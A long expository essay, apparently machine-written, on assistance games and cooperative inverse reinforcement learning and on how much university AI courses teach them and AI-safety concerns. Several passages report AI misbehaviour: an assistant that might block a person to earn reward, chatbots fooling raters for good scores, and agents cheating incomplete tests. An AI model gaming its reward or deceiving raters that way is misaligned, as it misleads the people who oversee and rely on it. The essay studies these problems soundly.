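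The paperclip game is fairly safe in this respect, because its natural code is also what Harriet would do if nobody were watching. It also lacks the bad equilibrium from Ruth and Colin's dinner, in which the chili bottle means nothing and Ruth ignores it. Colin loses nothing by moving a bottle, so he can do it at random. Harriet values the two items, so even if Robbie ignored her she would make the ones she liked, which would give Robbie a reason to watch her.

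### Why larger games are hard

If the game has more than one step, Robbie's plan depends on its beliefs about θ, Harriet's plan depends on what Robbie believes, and Robbie has to take that into account. When both members of a team have private information, this reasoning about each other can continue indefinitely, and the time needed to find the best plans may grow doubly exponentially with the size of the game.

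Assistance games are easier than that because θ, which Harriet knows, is the only private information. Harriet sees everything that Robbie sees, so she can work out what Robbie believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a planning problem for a single agent, a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives Robbie an action and gives Harriet a rule, such as "make two staples if θ is below 0.446". The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP with hidden states, which Braun's lecture covers. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ. The proof also shows that Robbie can forget the history of the game as long as it remembers its current probabilities for θ.

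The difficulty is now the number of rules the coordinator can choose from. If θ can take ten values and Harriet has three actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules at every step. With twenty values there are about 3.5 billion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids searching through them all by using the fact that Harriet knows θ. Once Robbie's plan is fixed, her best action can be found for each θ separately, which takes 30 comparisons instead of 59,049. The method also works for a Harriet who isn't fully rational. In the larger games that it made solvable, the person still taught and the robot still interpreted her actions as teaching.

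However, Robbie has to plan for every set of beliefs it might come to hold. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac consider this still too slow for a robot to do while working with someone.

### AssistanceZero

In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues worked on a much larger game than the earlier ones, most of which had about ten possible goals. In their version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with more than 20,000 possible actions and over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the building and lose one for each mistake.

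AssistanceZero simplifies the problem by fixing the person's behavior in advance. The assistant then only has to find its best reply to that behavior, which is a single-agent problem. In the paperclip game, this would be like fixing Harriet's thresholds and solving for Robbie alone. AssistanceZero therefore doesn't calculate how a person should teach, and it depends on a good model of how people behave.

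#### How the assistant plans

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. With various kinds of extra help, it built 7 percent of the house. One kind was to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The warning is a good classroom example of why the person and the assistant have to share a reward.

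AssistanceZero instead separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and searching through possible continuations. Such a search requires information about what will happen after each move and how good the result will be, but in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, as well as to suggest moves and estimate their value. The search uses these predictions in place of the missing information.

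With a simulated person, the assistant built 27 percent of the house. The person's building actions fell from 200 to 158, while the completed share of the house rose from 71 to 80 percent. The assistant did equally well with the search switched off after training, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during play.

#### Where the model of the person came from

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person. Those that only maximized reward finished houses much faster than real people and predicted people's actions poorly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best models combined imitation with some planning and built at close to human speed.

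In the final test, real people each built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitator. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would infer the mistake and remove the rest.

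This is strong evidence that assistance games can be more than classroom exercises. But during training the program could check every block against a blueprint, and few things that people want help with have one.

### Two results from July 2026

AssistanceZero works well in tests but comes with no guarantee. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved the first guarantees for players who learn by playing the same game many times. In each round, the person acts on a preference that may differ from the previous round's. The assistant sees her action, responds, and finds out how good the result was. The players' regret is the gap between what they earned over all the rounds and what the best fixed pair of plans would have earned.

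Even the small paperclip game has about 1.6 million pairs of plans when θ can take ten values, because Harriet has 3¹⁰ plans and Robbie has 3³. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching through them by noticing that only Robbie's list of replies matters, because Harriet can then pick whichever action gives her the best result. Adding a good reply to the list helps less when the list already has others. Efficient methods for problems with this kind of diminishing returns reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible score.

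The players' regret over T rounds, measured against that 63 percent, grows in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring constants and slow-growing factors. Over 10,000 rounds that is about 1,000, or 0.1 per round, and the regret per round keeps shrinking as T grows. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new plan through actions, regret grows only as the square root of T, which is close to the best any method could achieve. Over the same 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.01 per round.

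Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63 percent in every game, unless the problem classes RP and NP, which computer scientists believe to be different, turn out to be the same. This limit concerns the worst case, so some games can still be solved exactly, as students have just done by hand with the paperclip game. In that game, 63 percent of 69.27 is 43.8, which is less than Robbie gets by ignoring Harriet.

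A more practical limitation is that the person has to follow an algorithm too. Robbie can use fairly ordinary learning methods, but Harriet has to calculate good joint plans and change her own plan only rarely, so that Robbie can keep up. Real users won't do this, although they may do something similar when they stick to habits their assistant has learned.

The other result, from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, covers fewer cases but gives a faster method. Lazarski and Fisac prove that treating the person's move as a deliberate signal, their remedy for the misread block, gives the best possible pair of plans when each goal has its own signal and sending it leaves the person no worse off. Checking these two conditions and finding the plans takes about as much computation as planning for a robot that already knows the goal.

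The full paperclip game fails both conditions, since three actions can't identify infinitely many values of θ and Harriet loses 0.02 by signaling when θ is 0.49. A version in which θ is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 meets them. Harriet makes two staples, one of each or two paperclips, respectively, so Robbie can tell θ from her choice, and she loses nothing by signaling. The average total value is 72.2, compared with 51.5 if Robbie ignores her choice. An instructor whose students don't know calculus could teach this version instead.

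### Training chatbots on human ratings

Students who have heard how companies train chatbots often assume that assistance games are the same method under another name. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and usually train it further to imitate good answers. People then compare or rate its answers, a second model learns to predict these judgments, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

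The two methods are easy to confuse because both assume that nobody can write down the objective, and in both the robot learns about it from people. In the paperclip game, they can even lead Robbie to behave the same way. Suppose he plays thousands of practice rounds with different Harriets, each of whom rates the result at exactly what it is worth to her. The replies with the highest average ratings are 90 staples, 50 of each and 90 paperclips, the same as in the equilibrium.

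Training on ratings and playing an assistance game give Robbie different incentives once a rating can differ from the real value. Suppose Robbie packs the staples in a box and Harriet rates the box by looking at the top layer. If Robbie is trained on her ratings, Robbie gains by putting bent staples at the bottom. In an assistance game this gains nothing, because Robbie's reward is what the staples are worth to Harriet when she uses them. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same point about chatbots, which can earn good ratings for unhelpful answers by fooling the people who rate them.

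RLHF also differs from an assistance game in that it usually collects ratings for one answer at a time, so a chatbot has little reason to ask a question now that would help it give a better answer three messages later. In an assistance game, the assistant considers the whole conversation, so asking is worthwhile whenever the answer will help enough. An RLHF rater only scores answers, often for conversations that other people will have, while Harriet makes her own moves in the game, and the assistant tries to satisfy her preferences.

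In the textbook's terms, RLHF is a method for learning an objective from people and then pursuing it in the standard way. The finished chatbot may still ask what a user wants, but it does so because such questions scored well in training. The method doesn't require it to keep probabilities over that user's preferences.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with imitation, which is only the first stage of RLHF, because they could not easily apply the rest to Minecraft. They have not shown that assistance games produce better chatbots than RLHF. They also sketch how a company might train a chatbot by playing an assistance game. One language model would play a person with a task in mind, the chatbot would try to help without seeing the task description, and another model would judge at the end whether the task was done. For a programming assistant, the hidden goal could be tests that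 the code has to pass.

Such a chatbot would have good reason to ask questions and to look for bugs that the user hadn't noticed. It would gain less by fooling the user, since the judge has access to the task. But the judge and the tests are also written objectives, so they can leave things out. Vaid's agents cheated to satisfy incomplete tests, which suggests that a capable chatbot might learn to do the same.

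An examiner can check whether a student distinguishes assistance games from RLHF by asking what the machine is still unsure about when it meets its user. A Robbie that solves the assistance game is unsure about θ, and Harriet's next action is evidence about it. A student who answers that people have already rated thousands of Robbie's boxes is describing RLHF.

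## Checking what courses that use the textbook teach

A course can list Russell and Norvig's textbook but spend the whole term on search and machine learning. An examiner can fairly ask what Robbie is still unsure about only if the course taught assistance games. The answers to five questions show how much a particular course teaches about assistance games. The later questions are harder to answer because reading lists are usually public and exams often aren't.

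### Five questions about a course

| Question | What a yes proves | What a no proves |
|---|---|---|
| Does the course list the fourth edition? | Students can find the material in their own book. | Their book has no assistance games, though a lecturer may add them. |
| Does it assign any of the seven passages? | The instructor asked students to read pages that include the material. | Little, unless the course lists its readings by section. |
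| Does a lecture present the material? | Students who came to the lecture saw it. | The class didn't see it, provided the slides are complete. |
| Does an exercise use it? | Students had to work with it themselves. | Students could finish the coursework without understanding it. |
| Does an exam ask about it? | The instructor expects students to know it. | Only that it wasn't in that year's exam. |

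Listing the fourth edition shows only that a course has adopted the textbook. The other four questions are about what the course covers, and assigned reading is the weakest evidence of coverage because many students skip it.

Anyone using the questions should record "not shown" separately from "no", because a lecturer whose schedule says only "decision theory" may have spent ten minutes on the hotel example. Answering each question separately for assistance games and for the safety framing also helps, since a course can teach either without the other. Checking section numbers requires knowing which printing the course uses.

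### Two lectures in Berkeley's CS 188

Assistance games should be easiest to find in CS 188, Berkeley's general AI course, because three of their four inventors have taught it. Russell and Dawn Song taught it in spring 2021. In the closing lecture, *The Future of AI*, Russell covered the standard model, his three principles, a basic assistance game and the off-switch problem. He told students that in the game's equilibria the person teaches, while the robot learns, asks questions, asks permission and allows the person to switch it off.

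He then listed the parts of AI that researchers would have to rebuild without assuming a known objective, including search, planning, supervised learning, reinforcement learning and robotics. The list covers most of what students in a general AI course have just spent a term learning.

The lecture also covered current research on robots that serve several people. One result comes from Russell's 2018 work with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai. Suppose Ruth and Colin share a robot, and Ruth thinks the chance of rain is 80 percent while Colin thinks it is 20 percent. An efficient robot that starts by weighting their preferences equally should give Ruth's four times the weight of Colin's if it rains, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both will agree to this beforehand, because each expects to be right.

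Russell ended by telling students that his approach "isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics,' it's AI". On the same slide he warned that the standard model leads people to lose control of increasingly intelligent systems, so the class got the safety framing along with the formulation. The lecture clearly covered assistance games, but it is weaker evidence that the exercises did, since the topic first came up in the last lecture, too late for nearly all the homework. Like Braun's slides, Russell's give the two off-switch theorems without their conditions.

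That fall the instructors were Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, who had both co-written the 2016 paper. Their opening lecture, *CS 188* (Dragan and Abbeel, 2021), defined "rational" as "maximally achieving pre-defined goals" and repeated the words "Maximize Your Expected Utility" on slide after slide. Dragan and Abbeel recommended Russell and Norvig's textbook for further reading but didn't require it, and warned that the lectures would not necessarily follow it.

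Strictly, a robot in an assistance game fits their definition, since its goal of satisfying Harriet is fixed in advance. But a student new to the subject would probably miss this and learn the standard model instead. Dragan and Abbeel adapted the slides from earlier ones by Abbeel and Dan Klein, so the definition may be older than the fourth edition. The lecture's agenda also included what people should worry about in AI and how to fix it. Dragan and Abbeel may well have discussed assistance games then, so the right entry is "not shown".

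The two terms were only months apart, at the university where Russell and his colleagues developed the idea. If coverage can vary this much with the instructor there, a list of schools is a very poor guide to coverage elsewhere. The lectures are also five years old, so the current term's slides are a better starting point for finding out what CS 188 teaches in 2026.

### Seven courses in seven countries

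Courses that are more ordinary are a better test of whether the idea has spread. The seven below are general AI courses in seven countries. Each came first in a web search for its country, so none was chosen for its contents. They are still a convenience sample, because a search engine finds only courses with public web pages.

The Swedish course comes closest to covering the material. Linköping University's *TDDC17 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns chapters 1, 17, 26 and 28, among others. In the Global edition of Russell and Norvig, which the course uses, these chapters contain five of the seven relevant passages, including the one on assistance games, with its paperclip game. The reading on reinforcement learning stops at 23.4.3, shortly before the section on inverse reinforcement learning, and the course does not assign "Unknown Preferences", which contains the hotel example.

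It is unclear how many students do all of the reading. Chapter 17 is assigned with a new lecture on agentic AI, perhaps because the chapter covers systems of several agents. It is about 50 pages long and also covers auctions and voting. The reading for the lecture on physical AI, which includes the passage on robots and people, is exactly 100 pages long.

Linköping also shows how a sensible reading list can send students to the wrong chapter. Linköping University's *TDDC17 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the Global edition as the official text but also allows the standard version. A student who uses the standard version in 2026 will read about MDPs to prepare for the agentic AI lecture, and won't find a chapter 29. Official lists can also be out of date. Linköping University's *Litteraturlista för Artificiell intelligens, TDDC17* (2022) still lists a 2002 printing, which was two editions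 old by then.

In Australia, UNSW's *COMP3411/9814 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends the fourth edition. None of its thirteen planned topics concerns ethics, safety or where objectives come from. These subjects could come up in the tutorials, which usually include one or two speculative questions, but half the grade comes from a written exam and half from two assignments.

The German course, the University of Bamberg's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also lists the fourth edition. Its last topic, on applications, ethical aspects and open questions, could cover either assistance games or the safety framing. The department links slides for the first eleven topics but not for this one. The course's recommended reading includes two popular books on AI, one by Ray Kurzweil and one by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, but not *Human Compatible*.

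In *CP468 Artificial Intelligence* at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, Kotsireas (2025) accepts either the third or the fourth edition of the textbook, which makes sense if the course uses only what both contain. The term project counts for 30 percent of the grade. Of 22 groups, 19 worked on chess, path planning or the N-queens puzzle, where the aim is to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. These tasks all have a built-in objective, so they are the kind for which Russell and Norvig accept the standard model.

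*Course Contents*, the schedule for an Indian course, lists Russell and Norvig as the primary textbook but does not give an edition. The hotel example would fit naturally in the lecture on utilities and MDPs, and two lectures on reinforcement learning follow soon after. None of the lecture titles mentions unknown preferences.

The US course, the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *CS540 Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is much easier to check because it lists its readings by section. The section numbers match the US edition, and the readings for the first seven units include none of the relevant passages. One reading, for a unit on linear regression and support vector machines (a method for sorting data into classes), is section 16.9, which neither printing has. A program that only searched syllabi for chapter 16 would count this course as covering the chapter with the hotel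 example.

In the UK, the University of Southampton's *Module overview* for 2026–27 lists the 2003 edition, which is the newest book on its reading list. The other four date from 1988 to 1998.

| Course | Edition listed | Relevant reading assigned | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping University | fourth, Global | five of the seven passages | whether the lectures use them |
| UNSW | fourth | no readings by section | whether tutorials raise the subject |
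| University of Bamberg | fourth | no readings by section | what the last lecture contains |
| Kotsireas | third or fourth | no readings by section | what the introduction contains |
| *Course Contents* | not given | no readings by section | what the lecture on utilities contains |
| University of Wisconsin-Madison | fourth, judging by section numbers | none in the first seven units | what the later units assign |
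| University of Southampton | second (2003) | impossible with this edition | whether the lecturer adds it |

At least four of the seven courses use the fourth edition, but only one clearly assigns the passage on assistance games. No lecture title in any of the seven mentions assistance games or unknown preferences. This is consistent with low coverage, but coverage can be called low only if most of the entries in the last column turn out to be negative.

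### Old editions and optional books

Other universities besides Southampton also list an older edition. Arizona State University's *CSE 471* (2026) and the University of Waterloo's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assign chapters from the third edition, and lectures at the University of Freiburg roughly follow it. A course in Tübingen covers about the first half of the third edition, so it stops long before the discussion of AI risk in chapter 26. These courses all ran in the academic year 2025–26, more than five years after the fourth edition came out.

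Switching to a new edition takes an instructor some work, since they have to renumber every reading, and the chapters on search and logic teach much the same methods as before. The University of Calgary's *CPSC 383* (2025) lists the fourth edition under the heading "Extremely Optional", with a note that the third is "likely just as good". That is probably correct for the parts of the book the course uses, but it also means the instructor doesn't expect students to need anything that was new in 2020.

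Some instructors prefer a different book. The main text in the University of North Texas' *CSCE 4201.501 F25 Syllabus* (2025) is *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, and Russell and Norvig's book is optional. At UNSW, Russell and Norvig's book is the main text and Poole and Mackworth's is optional. A reviewer of a course like the one in North Texas should therefore start by looking up "assistance game", "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" and "value alignment" in the index of the main text. If only "value alignment" is listed, the book's readers may learn about the problem without learning Russell's solution.

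### When the reading and the lecture differ

Even a precise reading list can include topics that the lecture leaves out. For *A Quick Introduction to Game Theory* (2026), a lecture in MIT's course 6.4110, students read sections 18.1 to 18.3 of the fourth edition. The course uses US numbering, so the reading includes the passage on assistance games. The thirteen slides cover chess-like games, the prisoner's dilemma, equilibria and rock-paper-scissors, but not assistance games. Because this course was found by searching for courses on assistance games, there is good reason not to add it to the seven.

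The MIT course came close to teaching assistance games. The lecturer described fully cooperative games, in which all players have the same payoff, and explained how to treat them as POMDPs. The lecturer also noted on another slide that players can communicate through their actions, as Harriet does with her staples. One more slide could have covered the remaining condition for an assistance game, that only one player knows the payoff.

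A reviewer who checks only one lecture can also enter "no" too early. In *Multi-Agent Systems*, part of the Calgary course, Hudson (2025) used an outline that matches three of the four section titles in Russell and Norvig's chapter. Hudson distinguished agents with a common goal from agents with their own preferences, but left game theory for the next lecture. A reviewer would have to check that lecture before entering an answer.

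Other instructors teach Russell's ideas without assigning any of the textbook. *Stuart Russell: Responsible AI*, a set of slides from the University of California, Davis, contains the three principles and the off-switch problem, partly in Russell's own wording. The lecturer told students that a robot unsure of its objective won't disable its off switch, which is true only under the conditions in the hotel example. The slides don't define an assistance game. A survey of textbook readings alone would miss this lecture, and one based on searches for Russell's name would probably overstate how much the lecture teaches about assistance games.

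*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes a redesigned introductory course whose first assignment is to play *Universal Paperclips*, Frank Lantz's browser game. Students then write two or three pages connecting the game to ideas from AI safety. One prompt covers instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same subgoals, such as gaining resources. Others cover value alignment and the limits of human oversight. The course therefore includes an exercise on the safety framing, but none of the five prompts covers assistance games.

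*The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes a course open to students from any department. The thirteenth week has a lecture on "AI Alignment and Existential Threats" but no assignment, while the schedule does include assignments on planning, probability and generative AI.

### Exercises, code and curriculum guidelines

Instructors are more likely to set problems on a topic if somebody has already written some. The exercises for the fourth edition are online, and the printed chapters end with a summary and bibliographical notes. Pearson's page for the Global edition of Russell and Norvig lists exercises, a code repository and instructor resources on the authors' website.

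An instructor can search the exercises and code for "assistance", "off-switch", "Robbie" and "Harriet" in a few minutes. If the search finds a problem, every school using the book has access to it, though that wouldn't show that anybody assigns it. Instructors would have a simple reason to leave the topic out of homework if there were no such problem, but they could still set the hotel calculation with different numbers, or the paperclip game with three possible values of θ. Both fit on a page and have exact answers, which suits automatic grading.

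Curriculum guidelines are a different kind of evidence. CS2023 is the current set of recommendations for computer science degrees from three professional bodies, the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) reports that CS2023 recommends spending 12 of a degree's 270 core hours on AI. CS2023 divides AI into twelve units and puts material from five of them in the core: fundamental issues, search, basic knowledge representation, machine learning, and applications and societal impact.

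None of the twelve unit titles mentions objectives, preferences or games. Assistance games could fit under fundamental issues or societal impact, but the units on probabilistic reasoning and on agents are outside the core. A department that taught only the core could therefore discuss the danger of a wrong objective without teaching students the probability they need to solve the hotel example. Time would also be short, since three one-hour lectures on assistance games would use a quarter of the 12 hours.

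The guidelines also describe what departments should do, and Muzny and colleagues could not find any record of a university applying them as a whole. A study by Xia and two co-authors found that AI courses align well with CS2023, but Muzny and colleagues note that it relied on counting words and grouping courses with similar names. By that method, a course called "Introduction to AI" would match the guidelines even if the lecturer never questioned where objectives come from.

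### What the larger surveys count

Muzny and colleagues' own study, from June 2026, is by far the largest recent survey of AI programs. They collected data from 569 US schools, which produced 86 percent of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. Their software searched for department websites and used a language model to identify programs and read their requirements. People then had to check the results because about a third of the first links were wrong.

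They found that 249 of the schools, or 44 percent, had at least one AI program. The programs included 73 majors, up from 62 three months earlier. They could analyze the requirements of 66 majors and 87 minors.

| Required course | AI majors | AI minors |
|---|---|---|
| general AI | 92% | 78% |
| ethics of AI | 38% | 24% |

Russell and Norvig wrote their book for general AI courses, so the first row is encouraging for anyone who wants students to learn about assistance games. But Muzny and colleagues classified courses by type and did not record which textbooks the courses use or what the lecturers teach. A course that follows Russell's closing lecture therefore counts the same as one that follows Kotsireas's schedule.

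*How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and PD, 2026), a paper for the computer science education conference SIGCSE, reviewed 955 publicly available syllabi for AI-related courses at top US universities. Only 83, or 8.7 percent, included AI ethics, and most of those courses gave it one or two sessions. The common themes were algorithmic bias, privacy, transparency and social impact. Value alignment and loss of control were not among them, although they may be among the less common ones.

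The two studies count different things, so they seem to disagree about how much ethics students get. Suppose a major has ten AI courses and only one, a required course, covers ethics. Muzny and colleagues would count that major as requiring ethics, while Aljedaani and PD would find ethics in 10 percent of its syllabi. Earlier figures vary for similar reasons. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) cites one review in which 33 percent of 250 programs required a separate course on computing ethics, and another in which 12 percent of technical machine learning courses had any ethics content.

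Neither of the 2026 studies measures coverage of assistance games, and more ethics courses may not mean more coverage. If an instructor takes Russell's advice and teaches the hotel example as ordinary decision theory, a reviewer looking for ethics could easily miss it. Another instructor could spend three weeks on bias and privacy and never mention that a machine might be unsure of its objective. In *The AI Policy Module*, Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) report that their earlier review of computing ethics courses found bias, fairness and privacy much more often than effects specific to AI.

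Smaller studies can look more closely, but their samples also have problems. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, examined 24 syllabi from 16 US institutions. They found most of them by searching online for phrases such as "ethical computing course syllabus", and 18 were for graduate courses. A language model scored each syllabus from 0 to 3 on 20 criteria four times, as an instructor, a department chair, an evaluator from within the institution and one from outside it. The criteria concern fairness and inclusive teaching, so a course could score full marks without covering assistance games. Andrews and colleagues checked the model's counts of common themes by hand, which is worth copying in any automated survey because of errors like the Wisconsin reading in a section that doesn't exist.

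### What a proper count needs

Estimating the share of courses that teach assistance games requires a random sample. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen courses and finds none that teach them. If the true share were 3 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent, so the reviewer can be fairly confident that the true share is below about 3 percent.

With seven courses, the same reasoning gives a limit of 35 percent, because 0.65⁷ is also just under 5 percent. So even if the seven courses above were a random sample and every lecturer confirmed leaving the games out, about a third of all courses could still teach them.

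If 10 of the 100 courses cover the games, the true share is probably between about 6 and 17 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A sample of 100 is enough to show that coverage is uncommon but not to track changes from year to year. To measure a share near 10 percent to within three points either way, the reviewer would need about 384 courses (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03²). Aljedaani and PD's 955 syllabi would be more than enough if they were a random sample, and searching them for "assistance games" would be a quick first step.

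The reviewer should draw schools from the authors' list of adopting schools, find each one's current general AI course and count how many still use the fourth edition, because the list includes departments that dropped the book years ago. The reviewer can then calculate the share of courses that teach assistance games, both among all the courses and among those that use the fourth edition, which covers the material. The two shares could be very different if many departments have stayed with the third edition.

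The reviewer should also decide what counts before looking at any syllabus. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026), an early study that draws on 16 courses, is a useful model. It counts a skill if the course materials name it or an activity requires students to practice it, and considers separately whether the course assesses it. For assistance games, a lecture could reasonably count if it presents a machine that is unsure of a person's preferences and can learn about them from that person. This rule would include a lecture that presents the hotel example, whatever the lecture calls it, and exclude one that only tells the King Midas story as a warning.

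Many syllabi won't have enough detail, so the reviewer will have to write to instructors, and some won't reply. Suppose 60 of 100 reply and 3 of them teach assistance games. That is 5 percent of those who replied, but the share in the whole sample could be from 3 percent, if none of the other 40 teach them, to 43 percent, if all of them do. Instructors who care about the subject are probably more likely to reply, which would make 5 percent too high. Collecting slides and old exams for a few of the courses whose instructors didn't reply would help more than adding new courses to the sample.

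Finally, the share of courses that cover assistance games can differ from the share of students who take those courses. If one course in 100 covers them and has 900 students, while the other 99 have 60 each, then 1 percent of the courses reach 13 percent of the students. Russell's course at Berkeley had about 900 students in 2019, so including or omitting it could greatly change a survey's result. The reviewer should therefore record enrollment and report both shares.

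## Judging whether the concern with safety spread, and by what route

The boldest claims about the textbook's influence date from 2020, when someone posted passages from the new chapter 1 online and predicted that everyone who got a computer science degree from that year on would know that there was a problem. The poster added that if there had been a marketing war to legitimize AI risk, the worried side had won it. Both claims are about the safety framing, not assistance games. They need different evidence because the first is about what students know and the second is about what the field takes seriously.

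### Turning the prediction into tests

Taken literally, the claim about students is false, because the fourth edition came out only in late April 2020, when nearly all of that year's graduates had finished their AI course, and some departments were still teaching from the third edition in 2026. A fairer version is that most students whose course used the fourth edition can explain, without prompting, why a very capable machine with the wrong objective might be hard to stop. A survey of a few hundred recent graduates could test this. This version would be wrong if most of them mentioned only biased data and lost privacy. If most gave the argument, the poster would be right about what graduates know, but the graduates might have learned it from a podcast rather than the textbook.

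The claim about legitimacy is easier to test with existing evidence. If the worried side won, universities should now teach AI safety as a normal part of computer science, and AI researchers should think the problem is important and that the people who worry about it understand AI. If the textbook was the reason, the change should have begun after April 2020 and be clearest among people who were students then.

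### Courses devoted to AI safety

Universities now teach whole courses on AI safety. Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, looked at public course pages from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere. They found that the university courses shared three parts: how current models work, safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and practice in testing models and analyzing failures. They call their review illustrative rather than exhaustive, so it can't show how common such courses are. Some details are also inconsistent. For example, the review describes coding projects in a Princeton seminar, but its table lists only readings, presentations and a final talk.

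The word "safety" in a course title is not evidence that the course uses the safety framing. Tan and colleagues use it for recognizing common failures, planning simple tests and proposing remedies, starting from risks that include invented answers, bias and leaked personal data. In their description, Carnegie Mellon's 15-783 covers privacy, poisoned training data, jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its rules) and models that fail in unfamiliar conditions. These are serious problems, but a student could master them all without asking whether people might lose control of a machine. At Berkeley, where Russell teaches, students run the course included in the review, which has readings and two or three small projects.

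#### Where assistance games appear

The clearest example is Stanford University's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, a course for students who have already taken graduate machine learning. Its page lists four papers that the course draws on, including the CIRL paper and *The Off-Switch Game*, and one of its five sets of notes covers reward uncertainty. The course is explicitly about machines much smarter than people, so its students learn both the formulation and the safety framing.

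The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, which ran in autumn 2023, also covered both CIRL and existential risk, but weeks apart. Its schedule lists the CIRL paper on November 1, in a session on how people can best teach machines. Existential risk has its own session on November 20, with a different reading. The course assigns the chapter on MDPs from Russell and Norvig's textbook for the second class, so a survey that counted only textbook readings would miss both the CIRL paper and the session on existential risk.

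Assistance games were an optional topic in Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025). The course suggested 18 papers for its week on alignment in spring 2025, including the CIRL paper, and students chose which ones to debate. Each week had two debates, usually on one paper each, so if students had chosen at random, the class would have had a 2/18, or 11 percent, chance of debating CIRL.

Harvard University's *CS 2881R* (2025) lists a paper closely related to assistance games, *Inverse Reward Design*, for a session on scheming and deception. The 2017 paper, by Hadfield-Menell and others, is about a machine that treats its written reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. The course's listed readings include neither the CIRL paper nor *Human Compatible*, although several sessions list no readings. The autumn schedule from Stanford University (2025) for CS120, an introduction for undergraduates,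 has two lectures in the second week on reward functions and human preferences. Assistance games would fit well there, but the titles don't show whether the lecturer covers them.

*Human Compatible* appears in at least one AI safety course, in a philosophy department. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023) describes the course, which was planned for students with no knowledge of AI and required pages 140 to 152 of the book. Those pages are about the problem and come before the chapters in which Russell presents his solution.

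Some instructors teach the case against fixed objectives without using either book. According to the description of UMass' *CS 690*, a course on human-centric machine learning, the standard assumption is that somebody supplies the objective, but research suggests that this is often infeasible. That is very close to the first step of Russell and Norvig's argument, but the description cites "emerging research in alignment" and says the course will have no textbook.

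#### How BlueDot's curriculum changed

The best record of change over time comes from outside the universities. In 2021 EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group, began an online program on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is competent across a broad range of tasks. According to *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, one round had about 150 participants and 25 discussion leaders. The early 2022 curriculum introduced CIRL in its fourth week, which covered learning from humans.

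*Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* explains that the same team later ran the course under the name BlueDot Impact. By autumn 2025, a student group in Toronto used what TAISI (2025) calls almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. Its eight weeks cover language models, alignment, training on human or AI feedback, oversight, robustness, interpretability, governance and ways to contribute. A week on RLHF and its variants has replaced the week on learning from humans. A commenter on *How educational courses help build fields* noticed that BlueDot had also removed agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal agents reason.

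Within this one program, the concern about control survived while assistance games lost their place. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, a short version of the course, tells applicants that it is primarily about catastrophic risks from future AI systems. Assistance games probably lost their place because students and researchers could now experiment on real language models. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* says explicitly that another course left out research areas without an empirical machine learning component. Theorems about assistance games would be hard to include under that rule.

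| Course | Assistance games | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University, MS&E338 | two of four named papers | the subject of the course |
| University of Utah, CS 6960 | assigned reading | one session |
| Princeton University, COS 598A | one of 18 papers to choose from | among the optional papers |
| Harvard University, CS 2881R | not among the listed readings | sessions on scheming and on AI that improves itself |
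| Stanford University, CS120 | not shown | a lecture on supervising advanced AI |
| Carnegie Mellon 15-783, as described by Tan and colleagues | not among the topics | not among the topics |
| BlueDot's curriculum, as copied by TAISI | no week on them | the main concern |

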